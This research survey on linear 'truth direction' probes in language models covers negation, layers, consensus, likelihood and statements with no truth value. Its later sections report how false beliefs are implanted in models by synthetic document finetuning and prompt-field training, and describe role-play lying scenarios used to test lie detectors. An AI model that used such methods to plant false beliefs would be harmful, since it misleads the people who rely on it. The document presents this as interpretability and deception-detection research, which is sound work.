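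Despite the name "polarity-sensitive", t_P ignores the word "not" and tracks whether the sentence without it is true. The product τp is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", because the first is true and affirmative and the second is false and negated. It is −1 for both "Riga is in Estonia" and "Riga is not in Estonia". In these datasets, t_P behaves just like the close association that Marks and Tegmark suspected.

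Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), which are perpendicular. After subtracting μ_i, the activations are as follows.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | w from affirmatives, (1, 2) | w from both sets, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Riga is in Estonia. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Riga is not in Estonia. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
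| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A mass-mean probe trained on the two affirmative statements has weights (2, 4), which is the direction (1, 2) in the table. The probe separates the affirmative statements by a wide margin but misclassifies both negated statements. When the training set includes all four statements, the components along t_P cancel and only the direction (1, 0) remains.

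The same calculation works for any lengths. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, so its total for a negated statement is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(\tau t_G - \tau t_P) = \tau\big(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\big)$$

This holds even if the two directions aren't perpendicular. The probe labels negated statements backwards whenever t_P is longer than t_G, labels them correctly whenever t_P is shorter, and can't separate the true ones from the false ones if the lengths are equal. Whether a probe passes the negation test therefore depends on the relative strength of two features, and a small change in their relative strength can turn a complete failure into a success.

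Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They used labelled statements on six topics, such as inventors, chemical symbols and classes of animals, and tested each time on a topic they had left out. The AUROC along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the model predicts. German statements and statements joined with "and" or "or" didn't add a strong third direction.

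Bürger and colleagues say only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true and false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. So there are also features that correlate with truth on a single topic. The two main directions explained over 60% of the variance in activations they had averaged to isolate truth, but only about 10% in the raw activations.

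They also built a classifier that uses t_G and adjusts its threshold for polarity. They tested it on new topics and on lies. For the lies, they gave Llama-3-8B pairs of role-playing scenarios, one with a reason to lie and one without. In one pair, an estate agent answers a buyer's question about insects, and the house has termites in the version with a reason to lie. They scored the probes on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

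| Classifier | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Mass-mean | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression was the best method by a small margin on statements like those in the training set, but it did much worse on the replies. It may have used features that helped only on short factual statements. The set of replies was small, and one of the researchers sorted them by hand.

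Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a possible reason why a model might learn something like t_G, even though predicting the next word seems to require only knowing which words go together. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false statements along a direction, which improved its predictions of later text. This could plausibly happen with real text too, since an accurate article is likely to stay accurate. But a model could, for the same reason, learn a feature for any quality that neighbouring statements share, including how informed the writer is.

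### Model size and layer

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues blamed the language models for the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations for each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on the negated statements was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
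|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-trained version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

In the more capable models, all four kinds of probe performed about equally well, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, t_P becomes weaker relative to t_G as models improve. Bao and colleagues expected the affirmative and general directions to become more alike in capable models, so they didn't use Bürger and colleagues' classifier.

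However, the pass mark is very low. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 passes, even though it ranks a false statement above a true one 45% of the time. Bao and colleagues also used one layer per model, and the choice of layer matters a lot.

As the opening section described, a probe trained on affirmative statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled almost all negated statements wrongly in layers 4 to 10. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance t_G and t_P explain at each layer. At layer 7, t_G explained about 0.1 and t_P about 0.38. If the directions are perpendicular, these shares are proportional to the squares of their lengths, so their ratio is close to the 1 to 4 in the worked example. At layer 12 each direction explained about 0.33, and by the middle layers t_G was dominant.

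This helps to reconcile the earlier results. If the lengths are equal, a probe trained on affirmative statements shouldn't separate negated ones at all, and Bürger and colleagues found this failure at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Bao and colleagues also used activations from layer 12, in Llama-3.1-8B. Near the crossing point, small differences between topics could determine which topics pass, so success on four of the six is not surprising.

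Bao and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether weaker models lack a common direction for plain and negated statements or only form one in a later layer. Marks and Tegmark had already found signs that both layer and model size matter. In their 13-billion-parameter model, the directions that separated plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. At the layer they plotted for that model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite, but the 70-billion-parameter model had one direction for both.

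### Compound statements, counting and arithmetic

Truth predicates also have to obey the rules for "and" and "or". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on plain and negated statements in Llama-3.1-8B scored above 0.5 on both "and" and "or" statements for all six topics. They scored noticeably higher on "and" than on "or" for three of those topics.

Bao and colleagues then tested the probe on question answering, where it has to judge an answer instead of a complete statement. They sampled 20 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each question in a trivia test, and 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that it rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers, along with 7% of the right ones, so what it learned from simple statements carried over only partly to trivia.

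Poulis and colleagues built harder tasks from easy facts, including one with statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The truth of this statement follows logically from five plain statements, one about each city, so the T-schema fixes its truth value once theirs are known. A probe trained on plain statements carried over well to negations and "and" at layer 25, but its performance fell sharply on counting.

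Training on simpler counting didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. The activations did contain some of the information this probe missed, since a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Poulis and colleagues think the model handles a list of two cities by checking two separate facts, as it would with "and", so it doesn't need to count.

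Arithmetic gave similar results. Truth directions for sums appeared in later layers than those for facts. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on sums with two operations and even worse on sums with three.

Under the disquotational criterion, a feature can't be a truth predicate for a language that includes counting statements if it is right about each city but performs near chance on the count. But the model may not have computed the count by the full stop, in which case no probe could find it there. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell how often this happened. They also note that the harder statements are longer, which may contribute to the difference in accuracy.

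### Asking the model to judge

In most of these experiments the model only reads a statement, but Poulis and colleagues also asked it whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. Two perpendicular directions can both separate true from false, but the original probes were also much less accurate on the new prompts in some layers. The large change came from asking the question, since varying its wording made little difference.

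Including a question in the prompt also helped probes transfer between tasks. Without a question, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities. With a question, its average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. The model may use a more general representation of correctness when it has to judge something, or the direction may partly represent the "yes" or "no" that the model is about to give. In the second case, the direction would match the acceptance test better than the fact test. Poulis and colleagues ruled out final punctuation as an explanation by keeping it the same in both prompts, but their experiments don't distinguish between the other two.

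### How much fits on one direction

In the preprint *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026), an independent researcher, asked how much of the truth signal in small models a single direction can hold. He used pairs of affirmative statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting the model's activation for one statement from its activation for the other removes most of what the two statements share. He then found the direction along which these differences were largest.

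Swapping "true" and "false" within a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, so this direction doesn't depend on which statement is labelled true. The method still needs one label to fix the orientation, and an author who knows the facts, because each pair must contain one true and one false statement.

Vicidomini compared this direction with a logistic probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Pairs of statements | AUROC, dominant direction | AUROC, logistic probe |
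|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs mixed from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

He reads the gap between the columns as a measure of how many dimensions truth takes up. In his view, one direction is enough to represent truth when the model has learned the facts, but more are needed when it hasn't or when the statements are of different kinds. The gap is largest for the mixed set, which suggests that a direction that works for one kind of statement works less well for another.

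But a logistic probe also uses a single direction, so the gap doesn't measure how many dimensions truth occupies. In the example about famous and obscure cities, truth lies on one direction, yet scoring statements along that direction gives an AUROC of 0.75, while logistic regression gives 1. An unrelated feature can cause a gap by interfering with the score.

The gap is also less closely linked to knowledge than Vicidomini claims. He tested 14 models from six families, measured how many of 200 facts each could complete, and concluded that within a family the gap is smaller in models that complete more facts. His figures for the two Llama 3.2 models fit this. But in the Gemma pair, the model that completed slightly fewer facts had a gap of 0.007, against 0.098 for the other. In the Granite pair, the model that completed more facts had the slightly larger gap.

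His results on negation agree well with the earlier work. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones. When he mixed affirmative and negated statements and searched for the dominant direction again, he found one that was nearly the same as t_P and had little in common with t_G. So at that layer, the strongest difference between true and false statements was whether the sentence was true before any negation, even though every pair differed in truth.

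He also shows that the position of the activation can easily mislead. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that differs between the two statements, so a probe can detect that word rather than whether the statement is true. This lowered the average gap from 0.094 to 0.016 and made truth look almost perfectly one-dimensional.

### A universal direction

These researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "universal". Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and found that t_G also worked on new topics and in German. Poulis and colleagues deny that a truth direction is universal across layers, kinds of task and prompts. Both claims can be correct, because Bürger and colleagues mostly tested short factual statements, without instructions, at one layer of each model.

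Researchers disagree about t_P. Bürger and colleagues treat it as part of how models represent truth, Bao and colleagues as a sign of a less capable model, and Poulis and colleagues as an intermediate stage in computing whether a statement is true. Measurements by layer favour the last view, at least for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where t_P is strong in the early layers and fades later. It would also make sense for a model to compute whether Paris is in France before it processes the "not" in "Paris is not in France". The evidence covers models of modest size, and Poulis and colleagues tested none above 9 billion parameters.

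Neither criterion for a truth predicate requires a single direction. A predicate could use one direction for facts and another for sums and still apply to exactly the true sentences. But a researcher who wants to judge statements that people can't label needs a direction that also works on kinds of statements other than those used to find it. If each kind has its own direction, she needs labels for each kind, and she has none for the kinds that people can't check.

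Two other studies that Poulis and colleagues discuss suggest that some truth directions work across a wider range of statements and tasks than others. Ying and colleagues (2026) propose that models encode truth along a spectrum from general to specific, and that a probe may fail when the type of truth changes, for example from empirical to logical or fictional. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one task failed on others, but generalised better when trained on more than 40 varied datasets. If Hänni is right that a natural concept should need few constraints to find, a direction that takes 40 labelled datasets to locate is less likely to be one the model uses as a single concept of truth.

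## Separating truth from likelihood, consensus and lack of truth value

A direction can classify statements correctly on forty datasets without representing truth, if some other property coincides with truth on all of them. In a typical dataset, most true statements are also widely believed, and most are likely as text, meaning that a language model gives their words a high probability. Both properties therefore have nearly the same extension as truth.

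### The 20 statements that matter

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled statements, half of them true, and popular belief is correct on 980. The other 20 are ten true statements that most people reject and ten false ones that most people accept. The researcher compares a probe that detects popular belief perfectly with one that detects truth with 97% accuracy on every kind of statement.

| Probe | Correct where belief and truth agree (980) | Correct where they disagree (20) | Accuracy |
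|---|---|---|---|
| Popular belief | 980 | 0 | 98% |
| Truth, with some noise | about 951 | about 19 | 97% |

A researcher who chooses the more accurate probe will choose the wrong one. Testing on more statements of the same kind hardly helps, because a random sample of 100 contains only two of the disagreements on average, and about one sample in eight contains none. If she tests the probes on only the 20 disagreements, one gets almost all of them right and the other gets them all wrong.

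Her labels are also least reliable on those statements. If the labellers share the popular misconceptions, all 20 labels are wrong. The popular-belief probe then scores 100%, while a perfect truth probe scores 98%. The human simulator had the same advantage over the direct translator when its teachers made mistakes.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted in contexts where the truth exactly determines the answer the model is supposed to give. Neither fitting nor validation on more data of the same kind can show which of the two a probe reads. When such a probe later fails in a new context, the activations may still contain the information about truth, because the probe may have been reading the prescribed answer all along. The paper therefore calls for test cases where the candidate properties disagree, and for controls that separate a change in the probe from a change in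 the activations.

### Statements people get wrong

The researcher builds such test cases by varying the other properties independently of truth. In this table, we assume that most people believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| In France, Paris is. | yes | yes | no |
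| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | no | yes | yes |
| From the Moon, the Great Wall is invisible to the naked eye. | yes | no | no |

The first statement can't separate truth from familiar wording or popular belief. The second separates truth from familiar wording, and the two about the Great Wall separate it from popular belief. If she collects equal numbers of statements for all four combinations of truth and belief, the accuracy of a probe that tracks popular belief perfectly drops from 98% to 50%.

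Truth can't be separated from consensus for every kind of statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) presents a dataset with five kinds of truth, including definitional, empirical and logical truth. Its ethical statements count as true if they describe behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical, such as giving a jury correct information. Because these labels record a consensus, the ethical statements can't be used to tell whether a probe detects truth or only consensus.

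Past beliefs can help test whether truth probes track consensus, because many of them are now known to be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of a given era believed with claims that they rejected. A probe trained to separate the two was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe, so the model's activations encode what people once believed along a different direction from truth. This is some evidence that truth probes don't track consensus, but it concerns the consensus of another era, and today's consensus agrees with today's truth labels far more often. The paper also warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* likewise acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between objective fact and what people widely accept.

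TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is a more direct test. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes on TruthfulQA and three other datasets, and their AUROCs on the original wording ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The TruthfulQA result is evidence against the probes tracking common belief, but the probes were trained on that dataset's labels, so they may have picked up anything that distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones, such as more cautious wording.

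### Likely text and reworded statements

The usual measure of how unlikely a text is for a model is its perplexity. For a text with tokens u₁ to u_N,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right\}$$

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. A typo that lowers the last probability to 0.0025 raises the perplexity to about 8.9, although a reader would still understand the sentence.

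Likelihood is hard to separate from truth in natural text. Ravfogel and colleagues note that truth there is mixed up with style, topic and how often a claim appears, so they trained their small transformer on artificial data. Errors in those data replace the correct attribute with a random one, so no particular falsehood becomes common. People's mistakes are less random, and the same misconception may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. Marks and Tegmark compared their truth probes with probes trained on likely and unlikely text.

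Haller and colleagues tested how well true statements can be told from false ones as the wording becomes less likely. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them by machine into French and Spanish. They used ten models from four families and trained more than 2,000 probes. On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, a linear probe, a small neural network and a direct question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and the score for the direct question fell fastest.

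The neural network probe's decline had a slope of −0.43 on these simple statements, −0.47 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA (which needs some reasoning) and −1.76 on MMLU (a broad test of academic and professional knowledge). The researchers call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with a single predictor can't be below −1, so it is safest to use the figures only to rank the datasets. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, had the steepest decline, and Gemma-3 4B had the shallowest.

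These results don't mean that the probes were measuring likelihood. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset, to find out whether true and false statements could still be separated at all. A decline could simply mean that the model understands garbled text less well. That would also explain why its direct answers got worse. On the other hand, a feature for likelihood could pass this test. Suppose it gives these scores:

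| Version | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 5 |
| With typos | 4 | 1 |

True statements score higher than false ones in both rows, so the feature has an AUROC of 1 on each version. To distinguish it from a truth representation that is robust to typos, the researcher has to compare true statements with typos against false statements without them. The feature ranks every such pair wrongly, while the truth representation ranks them correctly. Like VINC-S, this test relies on the rule that a truth predicate must treat paraphrases alike.

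Two of the alterations didn't fit the general pattern. Translation made the statements harder to separate without noticeably raising their perplexity, so something other than likelihood was involved, possibly including machine translation errors. Negation changed neither the perplexity nor the AUROC of the neural network probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found lies in the trained probe and not in the model's representation. But a probe retrained on negated statements can use a different direction, t_G − t_P instead of t_G + t_P in Bürger and colleagues' terms. True and false negations can therefore be separable even if the model has no common direction for plain and negated statements.

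### A third class of statement

Likelihood and consensus are rivals that assign a verdict to the same statements as truth does. Other statements may have no verdict to find. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs three classes, which they define by how strongly the model's internal knowledge K supports a statement φ or its negation:

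- **True:** P(φ | K) is at least some threshold ζ.
- **False:** P(¬φ | K) is at least some threshold ξ.
- **Neither:** both probabilities fall below their thresholds.

To get statements of the third kind, they invented names that resemble real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and checked that the names didn't already exist. They combined these statements with true and false ones about cities, medicines and word meanings, each in plain and negated form. They tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

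Their probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. Most truth probes use only the last token, but this one considers every token in the statement. Training one of its classifiers takes three steps:

1. A linear classifier learns from whole statements, on the assumption that a statement in the target class has at least one informative token.
2. The highest-scoring tokens in those statements get a positive label, provided they come in the part that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", only "Latvia" qualifies, because the words before it don't yet say anything true or false.
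3. A final linear classifier learns from the relabelled tokens.

The researchers train one classifier to separate true statements from all the rest, another for false statements and another for neither. They then adjust the three outputs to get z₁, z₂ and z₃, and convert these into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}}$$

They also apply conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. Several labels in the set mean the probe is uncertain, and an empty set means the statement is unlike anything in the calibration data. With this addition, a two-class probe can also give the verdict "neither", whenever its set is empty or contains both "true" and "false".

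The two-class probes rarely used this option well, and often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. On word definitions in Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the mean-difference probe, a version of Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe, classified only 7% of the invented statements as neither. The three-class probe classified nearly all of them correctly. It also transferred fairly well between topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, probes trained on word definitions averaged 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. Probes trained on cities did worse, with 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word definitions.

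### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites. If they did, one might expect the "true" and "false" classifiers to point in exactly opposite directions, but they don't. For sAwMIL, the two directions had an average effective rank of 1.93. Effective rank is 1 when both directions lie on a single line and can reach 2 when they are perpendicular.

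The third class could produce this result by itself. In a toy model, for example, truth and falsehood could be exact opposites on the first entry, while the second entry responds only to invented names.

| Statement | Activation | Total with w = (1, −1) | Total with w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| False | (−1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| Invented | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 |

The direction (1, −1) leaves the widest gap between the true statement and the other two, and (−1, −1) does the same for the false one. These directions are perpendicular, although the true and false activations are mirror images, because each classifier also has to exclude the invented statement and so tilts away from it. We'd therefore expect a high effective rank if there is a strong signal for invented statements, whether or not truth and falsehood are symmetric.

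The evidence for a third signal is better, but it isn't clear what the signal represents. The classifier for "neither" often started working well in earlier layers than the other two did, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers respond to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens. If so, the signal may reflect only unfamiliar wording. A statement like the one about the oldest oak in Sherwood Forest would be a good test, because its words are familiar but a model has no way to determine whether it is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are a stand-in and suggest more natural examples, such as facts from after a model's training.

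The oak example also shows that their three classes don't divide statements by truth. The number of leaves is either even or odd, so the sentence is true or false, but they class it as neither because the model has no support for it or for its negation. Their "true" is close to Wright's warranted assertibility, with the model's knowledge in place of a person's evidence, and like warranted assertibility it may apply to neither a sentence nor its negation.

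### Moving the boundary

Fictional statements help to separate unfamiliar words from a missing truth value, because a model has probably read about places that don't exist, such as Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) adds fictional statements to the same three topics and uses the same 16 models.

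They first trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the actually true statements in the test set it no longer classified as true. They repeated this with the fictional statements and, as a control, with random vectors that had roughly the same statistics as the activations.

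| Topic | Invented statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled | Random vectors relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% lost | 0.4% lost | 1.8% lost |
| Medicines | 4.5% lost | 0.6% lost | 0.9% lost |
| Word definitions | 32.7% lost | 4.1% lost | 2.6% lost |

These are percentages of all true test statements. The original probe accepted about 70% of the true statements about word definitions, so relabelling the invented statements cut the number it accepted by nearly half.

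Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. In most of the models, the activations for invented statements were close to those for real ones, both true and false, while fictional statements formed a separate group. When the invented statements are counted as "true", the probe's boundary has to turn sharply to include them and still exclude the false ones, which leaves some real truths on the wrong side. The fictional group is far enough away that the boundary can include it with a smaller turn.

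Part of the difference may come from the number of labels that changed. For word definitions, there were 3,500 invented statements, 2,448 fictional ones and 2,469 true ones, so the relabelled statements outnumbered the true ones. The comparison is fairer for medicines, with 1,000 invented statements, 804 fictional ones and 771 random vectors, and the invented statements still did several times as much damage. For cities, the invented statements did little more damage than the random vectors.

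The ranking also depends on the probe. With the mean-difference probe, relabelling fictional statements caused the most losses on all three topics, and word definitions had the fewest losses overall. Dies and colleagues regard this as a fault of that probe, because it relies on the average activation of each class, and moving a distant group from one class to the other shifts the averages a long way. The explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment measures the probe and the model together. A direct test on the models somewhat supported the original ranking. Dies and colleagues put 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt as accepted beliefs and asked about real facts. The invented statements made the models abandon more truths than the fictional ones did on every topic, up to 36.3% of the true statements about cities.

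### Two truth values under each criterion

Contrast-consistent search does not allow for statements without a truth value. The sensible scores for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and its negation are both low, since neither is true. But the loss penalises two low scores, so training rewards the probe for confidently classifying one statement as true and the other as false.

Field's version of the T-schema avoids this case because nobody understands the sentence well enough to fill in the right-hand side. The negation rule then doesn't apply to it either. But the researcher has to remove such sentences before training, and she can't use the rule to identify them. The sentence about the oak stays in because everyone understands it.

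She could instead give the probe a third value. Let T, F and N be its scores for "true", "false" and "neither", adding up to 1. The natural rules for negation are

$$T(\text{not } p) = F(p), \qquad F(\text{not } p) = T(p), \qquad N(\text{not } p) = N(p)$$

A probe that assigns "neither" to every sentence satisfies all three rules. Rewarding definite verdicts would prevent this, but it would also push the probe back towards labelling sentences true or false when they are neither. The third value also makes consistency a weaker guide, because n independent sentences have 3ⁿ possible assignments instead of 2ⁿ. For 20 sentences, that is about 3.5 billion instead of about a million.

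The extensional criterion handles sentences without a truth value better in principle. False and meaningless sentences both fall outside the extension of "true", so the sentence about Staakess should be labelled "not true". However, most probing datasets contain only true and false statements, so their labels don't determine how the probe classifies anything else. Researchers who add other statements must decide how to label them. Dies and colleagues count a statement about Bikini Bottom as neither true nor false, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* labels "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true.

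## True in the world or held true by the model

The labels in a probing dataset record what is true in the world. But people who look inside a language model often want to know what the model holds true, that is, what it treats as true, correctly or not. To tell whether a model is lying, for example, they have to compare its answer with what it holds true, because an honest mistake isn't a lie. What is true and what the model holds true are the same wherever the model is right, so a probe has to be tested on the model's errors, or on cases where someone has changed its beliefs, to show which of the two it detects.

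A probe might also detect something else. Models can write as Aristotle or continue an article by a confused author, and to do this well they may keep track of what is true from the writer's point of view. Here is how three features that a probe might have found would score "Riga is in Estonia":

| Situation | The world's truths | What the model holds true | The viewpoint it has adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
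| The model knows its geography and plays no role | low | low | low |
| The model learned the mistake from bad text | low | high | high |
| The model knows better but plays a character who makes the mistake | low | low | high |

The disquotational criterion can't distinguish these features, because a consistent character's beliefs obey the negation rule just as the facts do. The extensional criterion favours the feature for the world's truths, so a probe that accurately detects the model's mistake about Riga counts as faulty. A researcher who wants to know what the model holds true would instead need labels for what it holds true, and she can't look those up. If she bases the labels on her own beliefs, she is in the position of Demski's Alice, who could judge Bob's beliefs only by comparing them with her own.

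A feature cannot track facts the model has no information about. But a model can have the information and still answer wrongly, so a probe may be right even when the model's answer is wrong.

### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately built models that do this. They trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. As in the benchmark for VINC-S, the models answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic mistakes for "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

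The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. The labels therefore fit two different features, which give different answers only on Bob's prompts. When applied to Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still picked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes picked the answer the model was about to give.

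In the hardest test, the probes learned from Alice's easy questions and had to judge Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here A is the probe's AUROC. The floor, which averaged 0.53, comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling, which averaged 0.87, comes from a probe trained to give correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the questions did not get harder, it recovered 89%.

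Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy questions but only 15% when it learned from all the questions. A likely reason is that Bob's answers obey the negation rule just as Alice's do, so his prompts add a second consistent set of answers for the search to find.

These results suggest that the probes don't track a viewpoint the model adopts, at least in the middle layers, since they didn't switch to tracking Bob's answers when the model took his role. The results can't distinguish what is true in the world from what the model holds true, because Alice's answers are supposed to be both. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to track the model's output when applied to Alice's prompts, so a direction can be independent of who is answering without representing truth.

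The researcher can remove the ambiguity by including training prompts where the two candidates disagree. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe fitted on mixed contexts recovered the truth from the final layer of the main model with an AUROC of 1.000. But the probe needed a larger training set and labelled examples of the rival candidate, so the researcher had to know what the rival was.

### Implanting a false belief

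To tell what the model holds true from what is true, one can change what the model holds true and leave the world alone. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct believe 24 false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- a system prompt, written to be as convincing as possible
- a direct edit to the weights that link a subject to a fact
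- synthetic document finetuning, which continues the model's training on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the fact

They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to pairs like "350°F" and "450°F". They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Synthetic document finetuning achieved this for most facts, but not for the most blatantly false ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

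Judged by the labels, the probe was right about ordinary facts but wrong about nearly every implanted one. If it detects what the model holds true, it was right in both cases. The results are also consistent with the disquotational criterion, because the two verdicts in each pair swapped together.

However, the system prompt also swapped the probe's classifications, and the prompted models often dropped the false fact when a second model argued against it. The finetuned models mostly defended theirs. So the probe didn't distinguish beliefs the models would defend from claims in the prompt that they often dropped when challenged. This result fits a probe that detects an adopted viewpoint better than one that detects a stable belief.

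Slocum and colleagues also searched for a direction that separates the implanted falsehoods from the truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events that could easily have happened.

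The researchers warn that a model could represent a fact differently without disbelieving it, so the results don't show that the model still disbelieved the facts the probes caught. They found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal something is. The synthetic documents also contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text does. The researchers implanted true facts to control for marks left by the training itself, but these can't control for a mark that only surprising facts receive. With enough labels, a researcher can find a direction that matches what is true in the world even when the model acts on something else, but she still won't know whether the model uses that direction to represent truth.

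The model's behaviour didn't always settle what it believed. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The same feature would pass or fail the acceptance test depending on which behaviour counts as acceptance.

### Beliefs that last as long as the prompt

A model can also learn to believe whatever a particular part of the prompt contains. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field at the start. They put new false facts in the field and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the field as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training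 on 10,000. When the original model acted on a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from.

To check for hidden disbelief, the researchers estimated which words the model's middle-layer activations would lead to and counted words like "false" and "mistaken". These words came up far more often in the original model than in the trained one, which processed a false fact in the field much as it processed a true one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the original model didn't act as if the facts were true, so the researchers took its readings on text that the trained model had written.

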